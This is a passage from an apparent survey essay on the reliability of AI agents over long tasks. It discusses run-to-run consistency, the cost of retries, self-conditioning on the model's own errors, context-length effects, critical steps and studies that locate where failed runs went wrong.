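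Research on reliability seems to point the other way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They switched off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Every model's outcomes were still inconsistent, and agents often failed some of their attempts at tasks they could solve.

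Their measure of consistency is strict. If q is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task scores (2q − 1)², and a model's score is the average over tasks. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. If 83% of tasks were unanimous and the rest split four to one, the model would score 0.89.

The tasks probably explain more of the contrast than the scale does. METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, so many of them will be trivial or impossible for any one model. A benchmark with more tasks near the limit of a model's ability would produce more split results.

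Consistency also differs from success, since a model that fails every task scores a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem, but smaller models could also score higher because they reliably fail hard tasks.

Results can vary widely both between runs of the same task and between tasks. In the example at 100 steps, at least one of two runs succeeds on 50% of tasks, and both succeed on 41%. If all the tasks were equally hard, these figures would be 70% and 21%. A wider gap between the two figures means that the outcome of a run depends more on chance and less on the task, and that an agent gains more from a second attempt.

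### Retries

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) studied the simplest form of retry. After a failure, the agent starts again from the original prompt and files, with no information about what went wrong, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of half its tasks and a 10% chance for each of the others. Its first attempt completes 50% of the tasks. Of those left, 90% are hard, so a second attempt completes only 18% of them, and a third completes 11% of the rest. The success rate falls because the easy tasks are mostly completed first, even though the agent's chance on any given task never changes. A similar effect can make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, because hard tasks drop out of the successes.

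Two attempts complete 59% of tasks in this example, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% chance. Both cases require an average of 1.5 attempts per task. The cost of each completed task therefore rises from 2 attempts to about 2.5 in the mixed case, while it stays at 2 if all tasks are equally hard. Huang proves that, when every attempt costs the same, allowing a second one multiplies the cost per completion by

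1 + (variance of the success probability across tasks) / (share completed within two attempts).

In the example, this is 1 + 0.16/0.59, or 1.27.

To measure the effect in practice, Huang reused recorded runs in which OpenHands with GPT-5 attempted each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified four times. The calculation averages over the possible orders of those attempts.

| Attempt | Total completed | Success rate on bugs still unfixed | Cost per additional fix |
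|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $10.14 |

If each bug's chance of being fixed had been 59.7% on every attempt, four attempts would have fixed 97% of the bugs. The average cost per fix rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four. Across 12 other combinations of coding model and settings, allowing four attempts typically raised the cost per completion by 77%, assuming every attempt cost the same. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the typical increase was 24%.

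A retry can still be worth its price. Someone who values a fixed bug at $5 should allow OpenHands a second attempt but not a third. This assumes that the system can stop once a reliable check, such as the benchmark's tests, confirms the fix, and that the agent learns nothing from failing. Huang's calculation leaves out the possibility that an agent has a better chance on its next attempt after seeing the error message from its last one.

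## Whether later steps are harder than earlier ones

Records that show only whether a run succeeded can't settle whether an agent gets worse as it works. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore score every step. This requires tasks, such as keeping a running total, in which a program can check each step, so most of the evidence comes from synthetic tasks and small open models.

The experiments point to four reasons why per-step accuracy might not stay constant:

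- the context (the text a model reads before producing its next output) contains the model's own earlier errors;
- the input is longer;
- the task asks for more output;
- small inaccuracies inside the model add up until they change an answer.

### Earlier errors in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether models can carry out a long plan they are given. Each model got a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

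The main test used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. The first turn is easier than later ones because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add, but accuracy on single turns kept falling as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of a total.

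To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

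Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but adding errors to that history made them worse. This may be because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn gave mixed results, since the checks used up the context and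 sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. None of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary at once without reasoning. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Today's leading models also reason before they answer, so the self-conditioning result probably describes them less well than it described the non-reasoning models of 2025.

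Self-conditioning lowers an agent's success rate only if the agent could still have recovered from its first error, because it makes the steps needed for recovery less reliable. It also causes accuracy averaged over a whole run, including steps after an error, to underestimate p, which is the accuracy of a step when every earlier step was correct. Unlike self-conditioning, the decline that remained after an error-free history breaks the assumption that p is constant.

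### Why results at the end of a task can't show this

The estimates from METR's repeated runs describe what happens within a task only under the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-step tasks and 50% of twenty-step tasks. At least two explanations fit:

| | The agent gets worse during a task | Every step is harder in a longer task |
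|---|---|---|
| Gets through a ten-step task | 80% | 80% |
| Gets through the first ten steps of a twenty-step task | 80% | 71% |
| Then gets through the last ten | 62.5% | 71% |
| Completes the twenty-step task | 50% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the agent's failure rate can be constant within each task, at 2.2% per step in the short task and 3.4% in the long one. You can't tell from the 80% and 50% figures alone which column is true.

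Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer, one can always draw a single declining curve through the results and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one. End-of-task results can contradict this prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when success is higher on the longer version. A proper test has to record whether a run is still correct at a fixed point partway through. In the most direct version, the agent attempts the same task at two lengths.

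### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao did this in four experiments, writing down the plan for each before seeing its results. The only record of that timing is in Zhao's own files, because the plans were not registered elsewhere. The task starts with a single digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Every correct value is between 0 and 9, and a 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task.

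In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each task length, reasoning before it answered. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both cases, so the prefix assumption was false for this task. Three more comparisons on new problems showed drops of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points.

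With the sampling settings that Qwen3's developers recommend, the extra failures came mainly after step 18. The first 18 steps were almost as reliable in the 48-step task as in the 24-step task. Among runs that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps of the 24-step task, compared with 13.4% in the same steps of the 48-step task.

A longer task has longer lists to read and requires more values. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This instruction added a sentence to the prompt, so Zhao also ran short lists with the same sentence as a control. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced accuracy on the shared steps.

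| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values requested, and the extra sentence removed | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence added | −3.3 (a gain) | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer input accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models, although it added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Asking for more had a clear effect on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but its effect on Qwen3-8B was too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. Some of gpt-oss-20b's losses came from runs that gave no readable answer (69 of 800 at the longer length). Even if all of those runs had been correct on the shared steps, the model's total drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

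It isn't clear why longer lists reduced accuracy so much. The model may have had more trouble finding its place in them, or the 42% increase in the length of its own output may have led to more errors. Of 1,066 first errors that Zhao examined, 727 matched what the model would have got by reading an entry one or two places away. But 402 of the same errors matched an entry five or six places away, so many of the matches are probably coincidences, which are common when almost every value is a single digit.

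Later steps were also less reliable within the long task. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be the square of the chance of getting through 24. The actual chance was 50 to 63 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B, averaged over problems, and 13 points lower for gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't require the prefix assumption.

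The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the model failed in 1.4% to 4.6% of runs in each block of six steps, about as often as in an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't show which change restored accuracy.

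These results also affect how to interpret the shape parameters estimated from METR's data. On one set of these runs, Zhao's method for end-of-task results gave a shape of 5.2, while a comparison of points within the long runs gave 3.6. Harder early steps in the longer task probably raised the first estimate. The same effect could explain some of the apparent rise in METR's data.

### Several tasks in one prompt

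Accuracy can fall with length even when no step depends on another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) found this decline when they combined several questions in a single prompt, each of which the model had already answered correctly three times out of three. They measured baseline accuracy in separate runs, so lucky answers during selection can't explain the decline.

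Accuracy fell on six of the eight question sets, and the other two need little reasoning. The per-question accuracy of Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model, fell by about 7 percentage points when it had to answer ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. If errors were independent, a drop from 99% to 92% would reduce the chance of getting all ten right from 90% to 43%. In another test, which used the whole question set and put six questions in each prompt, Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points.

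The models weren't running out of space, since most answers used less than a quarter of the context that the models could handle. Instead, they reasoned less about each question. In the open models, the amount of reasoning per question fell roughly as a power of the number of questions, k:

reasoning per question in a group ≈ reasoning when asked alone × k^m.

The median value of m was −0.54, so with ten questions each one got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Easy and hard questions lost about the same proportion, but the easy ones had been getting more reasoning than they needed. Models began to fail the questions that had needed the most reasoning. Accuracy fell on the same kinds of question when the researchers instead cut off reasoning at a fixed length, which supports their explanation. The researchers don't know why models reason less per question when given more questions.

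This explanation doesn't fit Zhao's chain of calculations. When the chain doubled in length, Qwen3-8B wrote more for each step it had to do (195 tokens instead of 144) but still became less accurate. When Zhao wrote out the same calculations as independent problems, output per problem fell from 54 tokens to 48, as Li and colleagues would predict, and accuracy on the first half fell by 3.6 points. So less reasoning is only one of at least two ways a longer request can reduce accuracy.

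### Which abilities suffer

A single accuracy for all steps can hide large differences in accuracy between the tasks within a step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a sequence of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had received so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. Its answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the test 20 times on each of two machines.

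The count was correct in all 8,000 steps on both machines. On one of them, errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling over the run. Mistakes about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Part of that rise came from the task itself. A code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until the run is at least that long, and the model missed more duplicates when the gap was 150 or 300 steps. When the gap was only 5 or 40 steps, it did no worse late in the run than early on. But it also wrongly flagged more new codes as duplicates later in the run, 39 of 3,740 after step 200 compared with one of 3,860 before it.

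Earlier errors in the context don't seem to explain the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of mistakes about duplicates still rose from about 0.1% per step to 1.3% on one machine and 1.2% on the other. The multiplicative model assumes that something close to this rate is constant, but the 1.3% and 1.2% figures are each based on only five errors.

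Serval also inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. At step 100 the block made the prompt only about 14% longer, but the model now lost count in all 20 runs on both machines. Copying and adding showed no clear change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced mistakes about duplicates but also made the model lose count in every run.

In another test, Serval changed the count in one of the model's past answers, making it too high by 10. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With an exact reminder of the correct count before each later record, it returned to the right number within two steps every time. Reminders also worked against the irrelevant text:

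| Added before each record | Runs in which the model lost count, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 |
| Irrelevant text and an exact reminder of the count | 0 |

These runs had only 200 steps, which may be why irrelevant text alone caused fewer failures than before. A single reminder after the first error was less dependable. Eight of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

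### Noise that builds up

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why longer contexts cause errors. A language model chooses each token by giving different weights to the tokens before it. To add two long numbers, for example, it should concentrate its weight on two digits and a carry at each step. If it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, its internal result is slightly off. The model still writes the right token if the error is below a threshold, because the right token remains the closest match.

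In this account, the noise grows because a longer task contains more irrelevant text that the model has to ignore. The noise doesn't pass from one answer to the next, because writing a correct token discards the small error made in computing it.

Raju and Netrapalli treat the largest such error in a run as a random vector with q components, each with a spread proportional to the task's length c. The accuracy is the probability that this vector stays within the threshold:

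accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ the lower incomplete gamma function, which is the same integral stopped at its second argument. The parameter r sets the noise level, and rc² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold. The parameter q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

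accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The next table compares this with independent slips at a constant rate, with both curves set to 50% at the same length.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% length | Independent slips | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

If slips are independent, every step carries some risk, so even short tasks sometimes fail. Accumulating noise does almost no harm until it nears the threshold, and then accuracy drops quickly. Someone who tested only short tasks would see a nearly perfect model and expect it to handle much longer ones. On very long tasks the accuracy falls roughly as c^(−q), which is slower than an exponential. (The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2q, but its own derivation gives −q.)

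Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on three reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, several kinds of arithmetic and the chain of calculations that Zhao later used. On that chain, the curve fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash gives nearly 100% accuracy at 50 steps, 59% at 100 and 5% at 150. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model with 59% accuracy at 100 steps would have 77% at 50 and 45% at 150.

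The formula fitted well in almost every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The fit was good once they told the model which method to use.

A good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The tests record only whether whole answers were right, and nobody measured the noise inside the models. The results fit about equally well if the noise instead grows with the square root of the length, as it would if the errors were unrelated. The randomness in the model also comes from which numbers are in the problem, so the curve combines differences between problems with the effect of length.

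Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce the noise. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, which labels every digit with its position. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, as their account predicts. But the new prompt also told Flash to check its conversions carefully, which could also have helped.

### From test tasks to agents

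Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents' failures, using other researchers' notes on failed runs to find cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. This happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. But an agent facing a task it can't do will also make one mistake after another. To show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, someone would have to correct the history and run the agent again, as in the running-total experiment.

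Nobody has yet run Zhao's test on realistic agent work, where it is unclear whether tasks that take people longer also give an agent more to read at the start. But an agent's context grows with every tool call, so accuracy may plausibly fall as the context gets longer there too. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the context short and handing steps that need much reasoning to a second agent that starts afresh. Zhao's restarted tasks support this idea, but they started from a value known to be correct. An agent that receives a wrong intermediate result might continue from it, as the model in Serval's test did when it kept counting from a wrong number.

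## Failures concentrated at a few critical steps

Steps can differ in difficulty without getting harder towards the end of a task. An agent fixing a bug may run dozens of commands that almost never go wrong and make two or three decisions that often do, such as which function contains the bug. By the chain rule, the probability of success is still p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, but most factors are close to 1 and a few are much lower.

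Suppose a task has 97 routine steps with an accuracy of 0.9999 and three hard steps with an accuracy of 0.8, and any error is final. The agent then succeeds with probability

0.9999⁹⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.990 × 0.512 ≈ 51%.

The average accuracy per step is 0.9939. From that average, the multiplicative model predicts a success rate of 54%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the task gains another 100 routine steps, the true success rate falls only to 50%, while the model predicts 29%.

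The hard steps also determine which improvements are worth making. Halving the error rate on the 97 routine steps leaves the success rate at 51%, while halving it on the three hard steps raises the success rate to 72%.

### How the number of hard steps grows

If the extra 100 steps had included three more hard ones, success would have fallen to 26%, and the multiplicative model would have been roughly right. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many hard steps a longer task contains. Write H(n) for the number of hard steps in a task of n steps, and q for the agent's accuracy on each. If routine steps never fail, the success rate is

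S(n) = q^H(n).

When H(n) is proportional to n, say cn, the success rate q^(H(n)) equals (q^c)ⁿ, which is the multiplicative model with a per-step accuracy of q^c. When H(n) grows with the logarithm of n, success follows a power law, in which every doubling of length multiplies the success rate by the same factor. When H(n) grows as n^κ, success follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ.

The next table starts from three hard steps in a 100-step task, each with an accuracy of 0.8.

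| Growth in hard steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to length | 51% | 6.9% | 0.002% |
| Proportional to the square root of length | 51% | 26% | 6.9% |
| One more with each doubling | 51% | 33% | 21% |
| Always three | 51% | 51% | 51% |

This is another possible reason for the low κ values in Hamilton's fits. A κ of 0.6 would result if doubling a task's length increased the number of hard steps by only about half and the agent did not change during a run.

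Routine errors limit how long the slower curves can last. At a per-step accuracy of 0.9999, routine steps alone have a half-life of about 6,900 steps, so success on much longer tasks would fall exponentially regardless of how the agent performed on the hard steps.

### Key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply the same idea to LeCun's argument about tokens. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which carry things like factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. The probability of a correct answer is then about

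(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that k grows more slowly than n, or even stops growing, because a book-length argument still rests on a limited number of decisions. They also argue that e_non approaches zero as the context fills up. If both are true, success falls more slowly than an exponential and may level off.

The paper compiles other people's results and measures none of these quantities itself. It acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The most relevant figure is from a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated strongly with its results on long-context tasks, while how well it predicted the other 91% had almost no correlation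 with those results.

If key tokens stay at 9% of the total as answers get longer, k is proportional to n and success still decays exponentially, only at a lower rate. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about 770 tokens, instead of 69 if every token had that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues' case for slower-than-exponential decay requires k to grow more slowly than n, so that the ratio of k to n falls. They hypothesise this in one part of the paper but call the ratio "small and stable" in another. The 9% figure doesn't show that the ratio falls as answers get longer.

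Errors can also be fatal at steps that don't depend on distant context. A wrong minus sign can ruin a calculation even if the right sign was obvious from the previous line.

Success levels off above zero only if e_non falls fast enough that the expected total number of errors stays finite. An error rate proportional to 1/i at the i-th token approaches zero too slowly, so the expected number of errors grows without limit and success still falls towards zero.

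Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 points, and they argue that uniform errors could not produce such a gain. But voting would also help if errors were uniform, because independent errors tend to give different wrong answers, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

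### Labelling the step where a run failed

With agents, researchers can look for the hard steps directly. Several groups have read failed runs and marked the critical step, the one that would probably have changed the result if the agent had done it correctly.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failures by 127 teams of language-model agents that take turns on research questions. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labelled every step of tool-using agents' successful and failed runs as correct, neutral or wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and classified the resulting errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; separate from Zhao's paper on hazards) studied agents that work through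 a command line.

The table gives agreement between labellers partly as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Study | Runs | Labelled by | Agreement | Where errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failed | Three experts | Each was unsure of 15–30% of labels; they settled these by discussion | In one hand-built team, most often with the web-browsing agent |
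| Fan and colleagues | 1,000, of which 528 failed | Two experts per run | 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.77) | Often at step 1 in question answering; later in customer service |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 3,100 | A language model, checked against people on 40 failed runs | Kappa 0.61 between two experts, 0.84 between the model and one expert | Labels give the type of error, not the step |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed | Two people, starting from a model's draft | Kappa 0.78–0.94 | Median step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |

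All of these labels come from reading finished runs. None was tested by correcting the marked step and running the agent again, even though Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. Their definition also allows the later steps to be corrected, so taken literally, it makes the first mistake decisive in any solvable task, even if that mistake was harmless. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover, and provides labels for 115 failed runs, which three annotators assigned by reading.

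Good agreement about which steps are wrong doesn't show which of them mattered. Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail through accumulated mistakes rather than one bad action, because a much larger share of steps was wrong in failed runs than in successful ones (62.6% versus 12.4% in GAIA). But their labelling rule marks every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrects that error, so one early mistake could produce most of the difference.

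Early errors are also weaker evidence for critical steps than they seem, because they are compatible with all steps being equally risky. Zhao and colleagues found the decisive error in the first quarter of a typical failed run, and interpret this as a sign that outcomes are settled early. About two-thirds of the runs in their study failed. In a 27-step task with that failure rate and equally risky steps, the median fatal error would come at about step 10, not far from the quarter mark at step 7. The comparison is rough, because failed runs include all the steps an agent takes after it has gone wrong.

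In other data, the timing of failures varies. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which covers 2,790 annotated runs, found that first errors in failed runs cluster near the beginning and the end. Fan and colleagues traced many step 1 errors to malformed tool calls or the lack of a workable search plan, while customer-service agents tended to fail later, by breaking a company policy or misunderstanding a new request.

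Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did act on their labels. In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, they collected 200 failed runs with expert labels, 100 from simulated household tasks and 50 each from GAIA and a simulated shop. Their method, *AgentDebug*, finds the root-cause error in a run and gives the agent feedback about it, which raised task success by a relative 26% (for example, from 40% to about 50%). This shows that feedback and another attempt help. To show that the labelled step caused the failure, feedback about that step would have to help more than equally detailed feedback about a different step.

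### Restarting failed runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located failures by testing the agent instead of reading its runs. They took failed runs by a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, reconstructed the exact state of the files and conversation at many points along each run, and let the agent continue from each point at least eight times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. If the chance is 50% before a step and 10% after it, the step lowered it by 40 percentage points. Over a failed run, these losses add up to the success rate the agent had at the start.

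In a multiplicative model where every error is final, a failed run's chance of success must drop to zero at a single step, whether or not the steps are equally hard. Shen and colleagues called a failure a *cliff* if one drop accounted for at least half the total loss, and *erosion* if none did. Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. Most of these failures therefore had no single fatal error, though the losses were far from evenly spread.

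The step limit may account for some of the erosion. Each continuation had only the steps left from the original 100, and 31% of continuations ran out. When Shen and colleagues gave ten of the runs the full 100 steps from every restart point, eight kept the same classification. The analysis may also undercount erosion, because restart points could be five or ten steps apart where no large drop had appeared, so a "single" drop sometimes covers several steps.

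The largest drop came early, 28% of the way through the median run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step where it occurred usually involved reading something, but so do most of the agent's steps. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent's sixth step was a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did.

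Annotators who read the runs rarely identified such steps. Four OpenAI models read the 47 failed runs and gave 162 labels, but only seven were where the chance of success fell most. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the labelled steps by running the agent from just before and just after each one. The chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 points or more at only four. A human annotator did somewhat better on a smaller sample, where the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

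These results cast doubt on the positions in the earlier table, even where annotators agreed closely, because annotators can agree on a conspicuous mistake that did not affect the outcome. The restart method does not reliably find one exact step either. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure, with about 276 continuations per run, identified the right step only 28% of the time, because several modest drops are hard to tell apart.

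Shen and colleagues also tested whether abandoning a bad start helps. In 30 of the runs, they picked a point where a fresh attempt looked clearly better than continuing, and ran 240 fresh attempts with the steps that remained. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. They calculated that restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake would have lowered the success rate slightly, partly because it would have interrupted runs that were going to succeed.

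### Steps the agent cannot do at all

All 47 runs came from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and only 21 of the study's 150 tasks met that condition. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and those 28 account for nearly three-fifths of its failed runs. There is little point in looking for a critical step in those failures, because the agent's chance of success was close to zero before it started.

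One explanation is that the agent lacks a skill the task requires. If tasks draw their subtasks at random from a large pool, and the agent can do 98% of the pool, the chance that it can do every subtask in a 34-subtask task is 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. The formula is still pⁿ, but p is now the share of the pool that the agent can do.

Missing skills are the extreme case of unequal steps, where accuracy on the hard steps is zero. Milder concentration doesn't make a task fail on every rerun. In the example with three hard steps at 0.8, each rerun independently has a 51% chance of success, and eight runs would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. Pass/fail results from reruns of that task therefore look the same whether the risk comes from a few hard steps or is spread over many.

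Random slips and missing skills both make success fall exponentially with length, but they differ in other tests:

| Test | Random slips | Missing skills |
|---|---|---|
| Run a failed task again | Often succeeds | Fails again |
| Compare several failed runs of one task | They go wrong at different steps | They go wrong at the same step |
| Give the agent the failed operation by itself | Usually succeeds | Fails |

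Evidence from reruns suggests that failure depends on something fixed in the task. In Shen and colleagues' study, all eight attempts had the same result on 105 of the 150 tasks, or 70%. If the agent's chance of success had been 68% on every task, matching its overall rate, all eight attempts would have agreed on only about seven tasks. METR's repeated runs show similar agreement.

But eight failures in a row don't prove that an agent can't do something. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight times in 43% of cases. A faulty test or a tight limit on steps could also make a task look impossible.

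*Aegis* (2025) examined cases in which an agent had gathered the information it needed but used it wrongly. With GPT-4.1, these made up 75% of failures in airline customer service, 88% in retail, 60% in file management and 33% in customer-relationship software. When the model had mishandled a tool's output, the researchers gave it the same operation in isolation, and it consistently got it right. They attribute these errors to distraction by other material in the context.

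A third possibility is that the task always puts the same distracting material in front of the agent, which may then fail every time at something it knows how to do. On reruns, this looks like a missing skill. But the remedy would be a cleaner context, whereas a missing skill would call for more training or a different model.

Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence, with the usual reservation about labels made by reading. They attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, most often an unchecked assumption, and 24.0% to a lack of knowledge. In one run, a command to enter a folder failed silently, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place before an error message appeared 21 steps later. Missing skills probably explain a real share of failures on long tasks, but a smaller share than the unanimity of reruns suggests.

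### Whether long runs end well or badly derailed

In some accounts of long tasks, runs either end well or derail badly, with little in between. Wang and colleagues describe a breaking point beyond which success rates collapse and failures change from local errors an agent can repair to "irreversible trajectory-level derailment".

In their results, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped sharply in all four domains once tasks passed a certain number of subtasks, although that number was much smaller for web browsing than for databases. But a difference between shorter and longer tasks doesn't show what happens inside a run, and labels that record only the type of error can't show when it became irreversible.

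Wang and colleagues partly attribute the collapse to small error rates that compound over dependent steps. But compounding at a constant rate would produce an exponential curve, which falls fastest at the start. A gentle decline followed by a sharp drop requires the number of hard steps to grow faster than the task's length, or accuracy to fall as the task gets longer.

There is better evidence that failed runs pass a point of no return. All 47 of Shen and colleagues' runs reached a step after which the agent's chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence. In the median run, this step came six steps after the largest drop in that chance. Agents often keep working after that point. Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied stopped soon after recovery became impossible, and in 24% the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps.

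Many failures still don't fit the description "badly derailed." In failed runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, Fan and colleagues' experts judged 64% of the steps correct, compared with 27% in failed GAIA runs. Chen and colleagues list quiet drift away from the goal among the typical failures of long runs, which seems more gradual than a derailment. Even among successful runs, 36.9% of those in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* contained errors.

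Pass/fail results can't settle the question, because they put every run in one of two groups regardless of how much the agent accomplished. Researchers would have to score how much of each long task was complete at the end and check whether the scores cluster near the top and bottom.

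## Chains with errors that can be corrected

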